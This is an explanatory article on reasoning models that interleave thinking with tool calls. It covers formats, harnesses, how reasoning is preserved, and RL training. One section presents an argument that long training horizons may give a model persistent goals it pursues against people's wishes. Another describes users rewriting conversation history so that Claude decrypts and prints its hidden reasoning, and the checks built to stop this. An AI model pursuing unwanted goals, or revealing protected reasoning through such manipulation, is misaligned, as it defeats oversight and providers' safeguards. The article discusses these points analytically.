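# Reasoning models that call tools in the middle of a response

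## Reasoning models, tools and two kinds of length

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, sometimes at great length, before it gives an answer. The first ones, from 2024, worked only from the question and what they had learned in training. Since 2025, the leading developers have trained their models to call tools while reasoning. The model pauses to run a web search or some code, receives the result and continues reasoning from it. It may repeat this cycle hundreds of times in a long task.

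Some arguments about which kinds of training give a model lasting goals depend on distinguishing how long a model reasons from how long it interacts with something outside itself. The two lengths were easy to tell apart when reasoning and interaction were separate activities. When a model calls tools in the middle of a response, it is less clear what "long" refers to, or whether the distinction is still useful.

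### The parts of a response

OpenAI (2025) introduced its o3 model with the example of a user asking how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. To answer, the model can look up the utilities' published figures online, calculate a forecast in Python, draw a graph and explain what drives the prediction.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model generates one token at a time, based on what is already in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The window has a fixed size, and the user's question, the reasoning, the utility data and the final answer all take up room in it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) lists a window of 192K tokens for M2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

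The written-out reasoning is the model's chain of thought. For the energy question, it might start with a list of the figures needed, followed by a reminder that this summer is not over yet and a plan for the first search. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

To search, the model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its input. Software around the model, called the harness, detects the call, runs the search and adds the output, called the tool result, to the context. The model then continues generating. Each stretch of output that ends in a tool call or the final answer is a step, and everything the model produces from a user message through its final answer is an assistant turn. If the model requests three searches and two code runs for the energy question, one call at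 a time, the turn has six steps. Developers call it interleaved thinking when the model also reasons between calls.

Tools differ in what they add. A computing tool, such as the Python used for the forecast, works out an answer that already follows from the data in the context, and a model could in principle do the same sums in a long enough chain of thought. A lookup tool, such as web search, brings in information the model did not have. An acting tool changes something outside the model, for example by emailing the finished forecast to a colleague. The calls and results of all three look much alike in a transcript, though it is debatable whether running a sum on a computer counts as interacting with the world.

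Developers train this behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-reward behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. In the energy case, it might depend on how close the forecast came to the true figure, with nothing extra for a well-chosen search. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training computes a reward, and a rollout is one sampled episode. When the episode is the entire response, the same final reward applies to every step, including the opening paragraph of reasoning, the third search and the choice of forecasting method.

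### From prompted loops to trained tool use

Language models alternated between reasoning and action before reasoning models existed. In the main experiments of *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, to do this without further training by putting a handful of worked examples in the prompt. Each example repeated a cycle of thought, action and observation. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model could search for an entity, look up a string in the page, or finish with an answer.

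ReAct's formal description is still useful. If A is the set of actions an agent can take in its environment and L is the space of language, ReAct lets the agent choose from the union A ∪ L. A thought is an action in L. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation; it only extends the context from c at time t to (c, thought) at time t + 1. So reasoning and acting already shared one sequence in 2022, and they could be told apart by whether a step affected the environment or returned an observation.

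ReAct gave the field a format for alternating thoughts and actions, but its results are weaker evidence that the format itself makes a model better. On HotpotQA, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for chain of thought without Wikipedia. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it beat chain of thought by 60.9% to 56.3%. Yao and colleagues also examined a sample of the HotpotQA failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under chain of thought and none under ReAct. However, ReAct had far more failures of reasoning (47% against 16%), including loops in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. ReAct did much better on two interactive tasks, a text game of household chores called ALFWorld and a simulated shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*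 (2024) disputes the explanation for gains of this kind. It finds that performance in ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, not from interleaving thoughts with actions.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) described o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to think productively in its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each problem. Accuracy rose steadily as o1 did more thinking before answering. In this account, o1 thought and then answered without using tools.

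Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could call tools over many steps and had an "extended thinking" mode that developers could switch on and set a budget for. Anthropic explained at the time that the model did its extended thinking before it started on a response. For long chains of tool calls, Anthropic suggested a workaround, a "think" tool whose only purpose was to give the model a place to stop and reason about what the other tools had returned. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, this tool and a prompt full of examples together raised the success rate from 0.370 to 0.570. Much of the gain came from the prompt, since without it the tool did about as well as extended thinking. Anthropic has since added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases.

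OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini followed on 16 April 2025. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools. According to the system card, a safety document published the same day, the models "use tools in their chains of thought", for instance to crop an image or analyse data (OpenAI, 2025). In the energy example, if the first search gave disappointing results, the model could now try a different search before answering the user. The main difference from ReAct is that a ReAct agent followed a pattern from its prompt, whereas o3 had been rewarded during training for responses in which tool use led to good results.

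Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 a month later, on 22 May. *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced "extended thinking with tool use", then in beta, which let the models alternate between thinking and using tools. According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not support this interleaved thinking, but the Claude 4 models do if the developer asks for it.

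By late 2026, developers rarely have to turn on thinking between tool calls themselves. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude 5 and later models think by default, and this automatically includes thinking between tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, cannot think between tool calls. OpenAI says its reasoning models can, and gives GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as examples. The practice has also spread to open-weight models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes work that runs across "hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps".

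### Two lengths

Reasoning length is the number of tokens that a model generates as thinking. Interaction length is the number of times it acts on an environment, or asks something of one, and receives a result. Suppose a response has N steps, with r₁ thinking tokens in the first step, r₂ in the second and so on, and one tool call at the end of every step except the last. Then

reasoning length = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

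interaction length = N − 1

A model that reasons for 30,000 tokens and then answers has a reasoning length of 30,000 and an interaction length of zero. If it instead reasons for 1,000 tokens in each of 30 steps, with a tool call between steps, its reasoning length is the same but its interaction length is 29, and each of the 29 tool results could reveal an earlier mistake.

Before 2025, only one of the two lengths mattered much for most systems. For an o1-style model answering a maths problem, it was reasoning length. For an agent in an external loop, where a program repeatedly showed a model the state of a web page and asked for the next click, it was mainly interaction length, with perhaps a short thought before each click. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do both, *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reported the two on separate charts. One plotted accuracy on maths problems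 against thinking tokens. Another plotted success at operating a computer against the number of steps, and Anthropic gave what it measured a separate name, "action scaling".

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) plots both kinds of length on one chart. It studies agents that carry out tasks on websites, and splits the total tokens in a rollout into tokens per step and steps per rollout. An agent can use the same total by taking more steps or by thinking longer at each one. The paper separates the two because another step brings in new information from the environment, while longer thinking "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has". For example, a traveller's agent that reasons at length about one hotel will not discover the better one on the next page. As in ReAct's test, the observation is what matters. This distinction fits lookup tools better than computing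 tools, since the output of a calculation is also, in a sense, a reorganisation of what the agent already had.

By the time of Claude 4, the two lengths had become harder to separate in practice. For its τ-bench results, Anthropic encouraged the models to write down their thoughts as they worked through a task, separately from the usual thinking mode. This extra thinking used extra steps, so Anthropic raised the step limit from 30 to 100, though most attempts finished in under 30 and only one went past 50. The step count of such a run doesn't show how much of it was interaction. Elapsed time doesn't show this either. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timely Machine* that a short piece of reasoning that waits on a slow tool can take longer than a long one that uses fast tools.

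The difference matters because people have drawn conclusions from the length of training episodes. Their argument is about the training horizon, which is how far ahead of a decision the consequences that affect its reward can lie. Roughly, they argue that if training scores a model only on the immediate results of each decision, a model with no concern for later results will do perfectly well. But if the rewarded consequences lie far ahead, training favours whatever helps a model keep pursuing an aim through many decisions and setbacks, and the model may then persist in situations where nobody wants it to.

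But one can measure that distance in tokens, steps or time. A 50,000-token proof written without a tool call is long in tokens, but nothing outside the model responds to it until it is finished. Two hundred short actions on a company's servers may take fewer tokens, and each one changes the situation in which the later ones occur. An argument about persistent goals could be right about training on long series of actions and wrong about training on long reasoning.

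### Five questions

The claim that interleaved thinking has eliminated the distinction can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

1. Format. Do thinking and tool calls now form one undivided sequence, or can an observer still see where the model's own text stops and the environment's begins? ReAct is a reminder that two things can share a sequence and remain easy to label.

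2. Training signal. Does a reward at the end of the episode strengthen thinking tokens and tool calls in the same way? Credit assignment, the business of deciding how much each part of a rollout contributed to its reward, might treat them alike or might not.

3. Control of length. A developer can limit tokens, tool calls or time. Does a single setting now govern both lengths, so that a model with more room both thinks longer and calls more tools, or can one grow while the other stays put?

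4. Performance. Can more thinking make up for fewer tool calls? For a sum it plausibly can. For the energy question, no amount of reasoning will produce last month's consumption figures if the model has never seen them.

5. Goals. If long training episodes do encourage persistent goals, is it the tokens that do it, or the repeated contact with an environment that answers back? A model that has learned to finish very long responses has certainly had practice at something, and it is an open question whether that something is the pursuit of a goal in the world.

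## What happens inside a response that calls tools

A small example in Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows most of how interleaved thinking works. A user asks what the total revenue is from 150 units sold at $50 each, and how it compares with the company's average monthly revenue. The model has two tools, a calculator and a way to query the company's database.

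### From question to answer

The developer's program sends the model the question and a description of each tool: its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. The model writes a short piece of thinking (it needs to calculate 150 × $50 first) and then a call to the calculator. Generation stops. The harness reads the call, runs the calculator and adds the result, 7500, to the context, and the model starts generating again. It writes more thinking (it has $7,500 and should look up the average) and then a database query. Generation stops a second time. The database returns 5200, and in its last stretch of output the model calculates that $7,500 is 44% higher than the average and gives the user the answer.

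Anthropic also shows how the response would go without interleaved thinking.

| | Without interleaved thinking | With interleaved thinking |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Thinking that plans both calls, then the calculator call | Thinking about the multiplication, then the calculator call |
| After the result 7500 | Database query | Thinking about the result, then the database query |
| After the result 5200 | Answer | Thinking that compares the two figures, then the answer |

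Both versions have three steps and an interaction length of two. They differ in where the thinking appears. Even without interleaving, the model has the 7500 in its context when it writes the query, so it can chain calls and respond to results, but it has to write the next call without thinking first. That does no harm here, because the model could plan both calls before it saw either result. Thinking between calls would matter more if the database had returned an error or an average for the wrong year, because the model could then work out what went wrong before trying another query.

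### Tool calls as text

The model only writes text and does not access the database itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes tool calls as a rather crude form of in-band signalling, meaning that the instruction to call a tool travels in the same stream of tokens as everything else. The model learns in training to wrap the instruction in special markers, and the software that reads the stream treats any text between them as a call.

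Anthropic does not publish its exact format, but developers of open-weight models do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, prints the instructions that the models receive. A special marker opens a block of calls. Inside it, the model names the tool and each input, and labels each input as plain text or another type, such as a number or a list. In thinking mode, the instructions also require the model to finish its reasoning, inside a pair of thinking tags, before it writes any call or answer. DeepSeek chose this tag-based format because it led to fewer broken calls, particularly those caused by a stray character in the input.

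Open-weight models usually come with a chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into the exact text the model reads. The templates for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 are both in files called *chat template.jinja*. For each assistant message, the GLM-5.1 template writes the reasoning between thinking tags, then any text for the user, then the tool calls, marked with their own tag. In the Kimi K2.5 template, each tool result starts with the heading "Return of" and the identifier of the call it answers.

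Models learn the format through training, so they sometimes get it wrong. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes invented extra fields when they called the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding harness. Older Claude models did not do this. In the faulty calls he inspected, the edit was correct, but Pi rejected the call and had the model retry. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. The failures stopped when he switched on strict tool use, which blocks any token that would break the tool's required format. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in a harness like its own Claude Code, which tolerates and repairs small errors like these. His guess is consistent with the older models coping better with an unfamiliar tool.

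### Who runs the tool

In the revenue example, the developer's program runs both tools. Each call therefore ends one request to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the model, and the developer's program has to send the result in a new request. The program keeps running tools and sending back their results as long as the model's output ends in a tool call.

OpenAI's *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025) shows such a loop with o4-mini. The question was which cities had hosted the Olympics in the last 20 years, what their IDs were in an internal database, and which of them had Olympic news in 2025. The model made 18 calls one at a time, nine to look up IDs and nine to search the web, and answered in the nineteenth response. Most of the reasoning summaries were empty, but the one after the Vancouver search included a note that the Invictus Games, a contest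 for wounded soldiers and veterans, are not part of the Olympics. The model then moved on to Sochi. OpenAI tells developers to assume that the model is still reasoning as long as its responses contain tool calls.

These loops can become very long. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page, the open-weight model from Moonshot AI can make 200 to 300 calls in sequence while remaining stable. If the developer runs the tools, a single answer can require hundreds of requests.

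The provider can also run the tools. Anthropic does this for web search, fetching web pages and running code in a sandbox. A single request can then cover several searches, the thinking between them and the final answer, without the developer having to step in. If the loop runs long, the server may pause it and return an unfinished response, which the developer sends back unchanged so the model can continue. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, if the model calls a provider-run tool and a developer-run tool at the same time, the API returns a response in which the provider's tool has not yet run. Once the developer sends the result of the other tool, the API attaches it to "the still-open assistant turn", runs the provider's tool and lets the model continue.

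The number of API requests is not a reliable measure of interaction length. The revenue question involves two tool calls either way, but it takes three requests if the developer runs the tools and could take one if the provider does. The assistant turn is a more consistent unit, since Anthropic tells developers that a whole tool-use loop is one assistant turn. Claude pauses when it calls a tool, and when the result arrives, it "continues building that same response".

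The model doesn't have to keep running during this pause. Since it works only from its context, a program can add the tool result to everything written so far and submit it as a new request, even an hour later. As long as the context is the same, the interruption makes no difference. But the developer's program has to include the model's thinking in that context.

### How the reasoning survives the pause

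Anthropic and OpenAI do not show developers the raw chain of thought, which complicates oversight. Developers who use their models therefore have to pass back reasoning they cannot read.

Anthropic returns each stretch of reasoning as a thinking block. The readable part is a summary or, by default on many models, empty. The block also holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends the block back with the tool result, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original thinking back in the context. The API ignores any text a developer writes into an empty block, so developers cannot use it to insert ideas into the model's reasoning. The API rejects a request if the developer has reordered the blocks in the latest response, left some of them out, or otherwise rebuilt the message. If a developer switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, the API silently turns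 thinking off for that request instead of returning an error, which makes the problem harder to debug.

OpenAI's equivalent is the reasoning item. A developer can let OpenAI store the conversation and refer to the previous response by its ID, or keep the history and send the items back in encrypted form. In its 2025 guide, OpenAI warned that the API would return an error if the history lacked the reasoning items or the function calls.

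The Chinese open-weight models return their reasoning as ordinary text, but much the same rule applies. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* requires developers who use tools to send the reasoning back in all later requests, and the API gives an error if they don't. Moonshot AI's *use thinking models* asks for the complete assistant message, not only the final answer. SiliconFlow's *interleaved thinking*, a guide from a company that hosts other firms' models, applies the rule to GLM-4.7's reasoning both before the first call and after tool results.

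DeepSeek's guide includes a sample run in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. Each part of the run is labelled with the number of the user's question, followed by the number of the step. In 1.1, the model reasons that it needs today's date and calls a tool to get it. In 1.2, it works out tomorrow's date and requests the forecast, and in 1.3 it answers.

### When the user writes again

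Models that keep their reasoning through a tool loop differ in whether they still keep it after the user's next message. Earlier models usually discarded it. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, dropped it as soon as a second round of messages arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this was wasteful with tools, because the model had to reason through the whole problem again for every call. V3.2 therefore kept its reasoning while only tool results came in. When the user wrote something new, it dropped the reasoning but kept the old tool calls and results. DeepSeek-V4, which has a much larger context window of a million tokens, keeps the reasoning across user messages too if the conversation involves tools.

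Other developers have moved the same way, as their default settings show.

| Models | Earlier reasoning when the user writes again | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Discard | Anthropic |
| Later Claude models | Keep | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Leave out of the context | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 models | Keep | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Discard | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
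| DeepSeek-V4 | Keep with tools, discard in ordinary chat | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GLM-5.1 | Discard unless the developer changes a setting | *chat template.jinja* |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Always keep | Moonshot AI |

The GLM template applies the rule with a single condition. It writes out an assistant message's reasoning only if the message comes after the last user message. For earlier messages, it writes only the closing thinking tag in place of the reasoning. Fireworks AI, another hosting company, says that Alibaba's open-weight models Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 have a similar switch.

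Keeping old reasoning takes up room in the context window, and the developer pays for it again as input. The reasoning also doesn't always carry over to another model. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only from their own family, so a conversation that moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 loses its earlier reasoning.

Whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning also depends on how the harness labels each message. Every message has a role, such as user, assistant or tool. Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, send tool results to the model with the role of user. V3.2's template treats these results as new user messages and removes the earlier reasoning. DeepSeek recommends running the model without thinking in such harnesses. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, V3.2 scored 46.4 with thinking in the Claude Code harness and 39.3 without thinking in Terminus. The two runs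 differ in both harness and mode, so the gap doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

### Checks on edited histories

When a developer sends back a thinking block from one of Anthropic's newest models, the API checks whether the instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages are the same as when the model produced it. If something has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the affected blocks instead. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

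The purpose is to prevent distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's reasoning without permission. Encryption alone was not enough, because a user could rewrite the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

The check also catches harmless changes. Anthropic's developer guide to the feature, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists several, such as updating the date in the instructions, adding a tool halfway through a session or shortening old tool results to save space. OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. Rewriting an earlier tool result makes its API remove the reasoning that followed, but deleting a whole item does not by itself.

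On these models, a developer can return any result they like from a tool, but can't change it later without losing the thoughts that came after it.

### What the earlier thinking is worth

In the first week after MiniMax released M2, many applications failed to return the model's earlier thinking, partly because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send it. MiniMax (2025) therefore measured the effect and published M2's scores with and without the earlier thinking.

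| Test | Thinking kept | Thinking dropped | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench (simulated customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (another test of agents) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

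The differences are all in the same direction, but their size varies a lot. The gap in bug fixing is small, possibly because much of the progress is visible in the files, so a model that has lost its notes can read the code again. A search for an obscure fact leaves less of a record. The model may need to remember which leads it has ruled out and why, and it can't recover that from the search results alone.

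The figure of 87 on τ²-bench calls for some caution, because *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives M2 only 76.9 on that test, averaged over its three categories. Scores depend heavily on the category. The V3.2 model got 63.8 on the airline tasks and 96.2 on the telecom ones, so MiniMax may have used a different selection of categories. Three of the other high scores match the results on MiniMax's own model card for M2.

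A more general limitation is that M2 works best when its earlier thinking stays in its context, as MiniMax stresses. Removing that thinking puts the model in a situation it was not built for. For the same reason, Fireworks AI advises developers to handle old reasoning the same way in training and in use. The comparison is good evidence that M2 depends on its earlier thinking, but weaker evidence that a model trained to work without it would be so much worse.

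Tests on other models found smaller gains. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping the thinking improved reasoning models by about 2–5% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of function calling. *DeepTool* (2026) found an improvement on all seven of its benchmarks, including 3.2% on MATH500, a set of maths problems. Its explanation is that a model without its earlier thinking has to keep reconstructing its constraints, hypotheses and partial conclusions from the tool outputs.

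Anthropic states that keeping thinking blocks has no negative effect on performance, but Ronacher found a small exception with Pi. When he removed the thinking blocks from the history of the troublesome session, Opus 4.8's rate of malformed calls fell by half. This result covers only one session and one tool, and it concerns the form of the calls rather than the quality of the work. Still, a model's old reasoning influences what it writes next, and does not always help.

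### Where the model's text ends

So is a response of this kind one thing or several? *DEEPMED* (2026), which describes an agent for medical research, has a compact notation for it. A reasoning model without tools produces a trace of the form

T = ⟨x, CoT, y⟩

where x is the question, CoT the chain of thought and y the answer. With K tool calls, the trace becomes

T = ⟨x, (CoT₁, call₁, result₁), …, (CoT_K, call_K, result_K), y⟩

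*DEEPMED* calls each bracket a turn, while Anthropic calls everything from x to y one turn. Either usage is reasonable. Interleaved thinking puts the whole trace, both reasoning and interaction, in one sequence in one context, so each token the model writes can depend on all the thoughts and results before it.

Tool results are easy to find inside a response because the model stops at every call and other software supplies the next piece of text. When a response streams to the developer's screen, a call to one of Anthropic's own tools arrives bit by bit as the model writes it, whereas the result arrives all at once. The harness also labels each result and ties it to its call. One can therefore measure the lengths of the model's text and the tool results separately, even when the thinking is hidden, because OpenAI, for example, reports the number of reasoning tokens without showing their content.

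Models can write more than reasoning between tool calls. Recent Claude models can also write short progress updates for the person watching. Both come back as thinking blocks, and a developer can't tell them apart when summaries are switched on. OpenAI asks developers who use GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to label such updates as commentary, because the model may treat unlabeled ones in its history as final answers.

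Counting calls can also be ambiguous. Anthropic lets a model use some tools from inside code it has written, and the newer versions of its web search work this way by default. One piece of code may run several searches, so the interaction length is either one or several, depending on whether one counts the code or the searches.

The text a tool returns may also be written by a language model. In OpenAI's Olympic example, the search tool called GPT-4o mini with instructions to search the web and reply with the result. *DEEPMED*'s tool for visiting web pages returns a summary tailored to the goal the agent gave it. "Environment" here must therefore mean anything not generated by the model calling the tool.

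A computing tool such as the calculator and a lookup tool such as the database look alike in the transcript. A reader can see that a result came from outside the model, but must check the tool itself to know whether the result was new information and whether the call changed anything.

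## How models are trained to call tools while reasoning

OpenAI has said that it used reinforcement learning to train o3 to use tools, but it has not published the training tasks, the reward or the algorithm, or said whether the model first learned from written examples. Most public knowledge about this kind of training comes from research groups that trained smaller open-weight models and described their methods. Those methods have a lot in common, though OpenAI's may differ.

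### Examples first, then trial and error

Training usually has two stages. The first is a supervised warm-up, also known as a cold start, in which the model learns to predict each next token in example responses that use tools. It learns where to put the call markers, what a sensible call looks like and how to continue from a result. The second stage is reinforcement learning with working tools and an outcome reward.

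Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the training examples for *ReTool* by rewriting existing chains of thought that solved maths problems in words alone. Human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first filtered out the bad ones. The researchers then replaced hand calculations with Python snippets and their output, checked the format, and discarded any example whose final answer was wrong.

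During reinforcement learning, the model ran its code in a sandbox, an isolated place to run programs, which returned both output and error messages. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Since there was no reward for running code in itself, the model had to learn by trial and error when code was useful.

ReTool started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 26.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME before training, 40.9% after the warm-up and 67.0% after reinforcement learning.

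Not everyone uses a warm-up. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, started reinforcement learning directly from base models, which have only been trained to predict text. They argue that imitation ties a model to its teacher's habits. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions with a pool of 137 tools, and found that the warm-up helped at least as much as the reinforcement learning. The tools probably explain the difference. A base model trained on a lot of Python will write some without a warm-up, but it's unlikely to find the right chain of chemistry functions by chance, each with a molecule or formula in exactly the right notation.

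### The masked objective

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for turning rewards into changes to the model. Many of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. The model writes G rollouts in answer to a question x, and each receives a reward r. The advantage of rollout i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

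Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1 / Σₜ mᵢ,ₜ) Σₜ mᵢ,ₜ · min( ρᵢ,ₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ,ₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL ]

Here E is the average over questions and sampled groups, i runs over the rollouts in a group, and t runs over the tokens in a rollout. The other symbols are:

- mᵢ,ₜ is the mask. It equals 1 if the model generated token t and 0 if the token is part of a tool result.
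- ρᵢ,ₜ is the probability that the current model gives to token t, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the rollout. Both probabilities depend on the question and on everything earlier in the rollout.
- The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that the model gains nothing by moving much further in a rewarded direction on the strength of one batch.
- D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and β sets how much that drift costs. Several of the projects below leave this term out.

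*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this form for a model that learns to search. The paper sets ε to 0.2 and applies the mask to the drift term too.

Suppose a model answers a factual question four times, searching as it goes, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Calculation | Advantage |
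|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 | +1 |

Suppose the first rollout contains 300 tokens of thinking, a 20-token search call, 600 tokens of search results, and 80 more tokens of thinking and answer. The mask is 1 on the 400 tokens the model wrote and 0 on the search results, so the update doesn't push the model towards or away from the results. Each of the 400 tokens has an advantage of +1 and a weight of 1/400, so the update pushes the model towards the thinking, the search call and the answer alike. In the second and third rollouts, the update pushes the model away from everything it wrote, and the search results are again masked.

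If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Training therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

The mask is necessary because the model did not choose the words in the search results. Without it, 600 of the 1,000 tokens in the first rollout would be text from Wikipedia, and most of the update would train the model to recite that text. The failed rollouts would make it worse at predicting other articles. Li and colleagues mask the output of code for a similar reason, to keep the model from memorising particular outputs.

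Jin and colleagues trained models with and without the mask, using PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second neural network. On average over seven sets of questions, the 7B model answered 43.1% correctly with the mask and 34.3% without it, and the 3B model answered 30.3% correctly with it and 26.2% without. The 7B model did better with the mask on all seven sets, but the 3B model did slightly worse with it on two.

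The masked search results stay in the model's context, and the probability of each later token depends on them. The model therefore learns what to write after reading the results, but not to write the results itself.

The training signal therefore separates the model's tokens from the environment's exactly, token by token, but treats thinking and tool calls alike. Both have a mask of 1 and, in this basic form, the same advantage, although some newer methods divide the credit among steps.

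### Three systems from early 2025

Search-R1, ToRL and ReTool appeared in March and April 2025, around the time OpenAI released o3. Each rewarded the model for a correct final answer and masked tool results out of the training loss.

| System | Tool | Model | Accuracy with the tool | Reinforcement learning without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia search | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% on seven sets of factual questions | 27.6% |
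| ToRL | Python | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.3% on the 2024 AIME | about 14 points lower |
| ReTool | Python | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.0% on the 2024 AIME | 40.0% |

Search-R1 had no warm-up. Its prompt told the model to reason whenever it got new information and to search if it lacked some knowledge. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model could take at most four actions. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly. In relative terms, the best 7B model did 41% better, and the best 3B model 20% better, than a standard method that retrieves passages once, before the model starts writing. Training used only two of the seven question sets, but the 7B model's gains extended to the other five.

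One question in the Search-R1 paper is where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained without search wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and answered McComb, Mississippi. It also ran a third search, on McComb, which Jin and colleagues describe as the model verifying its own conclusion. That description is generous, because the model already had the answer and the search was redundant.

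ToRL trained 1.5B and 7B models on 28,740 competition problems. In the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. ToRL's AIME score of 43.3% represents only 13 correct answers, because the AIME has 30 problems a year and Li and colleagues tested one deterministic answer to each. ReTool's figures are more reliable because they average 32 attempts per problem. ReTool reached its score in 400 training steps, while the version without code took 1,080 steps to reach 40.0%.

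The effect of reinforcement learning on response length depended on whether the tool computed or looked up information. ReTool's responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as short programs replaced long written-out calculations. By the end of training, nearly 98% of its responses contained code, and the code came earlier in the response. Search-R1's responses also shrank at first, as the model dropped filler words, but then grew as it learned to search more often, partly because the retrieved passages added length.

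### Reasoning models that ignored their tools

The models in the table above did not already have a strong habit of reasoning at length in words. Feng and colleagues also trained a 32B model that had learned this habit from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and it reached 72.5% on the 2024 AIME. Without training in tool use, a reasoning model may rarely use its tools. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 thinking models a Python tool and collected 400 attempts at BeyondAIME, a set of maths problems harder than the AIME. The 4B model averaged 0.07 calls per attempt, and the 30B model's average rounded to 0.00.

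Their accuracy still fell with the tool available but unused, from 54.3% to 50.3% for the 4B model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the 30B model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking models' reasoning is easy to disrupt. But in their results, an ordinary Qwen3 model without the long thinking, which made 1.38 calls per attempt, fell further, from 51.3% to 39.5%. The problem may have more to do with unfamiliar prompts than with thinking models in particular.

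When a thinking model did call the tool, the call could come too late to help. In one problem, the 30B model had to count arrangements that differ by more than a rotation or reflection. Working in words, it got 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then called the tool once, near the end, with its mistaken assumptions written into the code. The program rounded down, which hid the error, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

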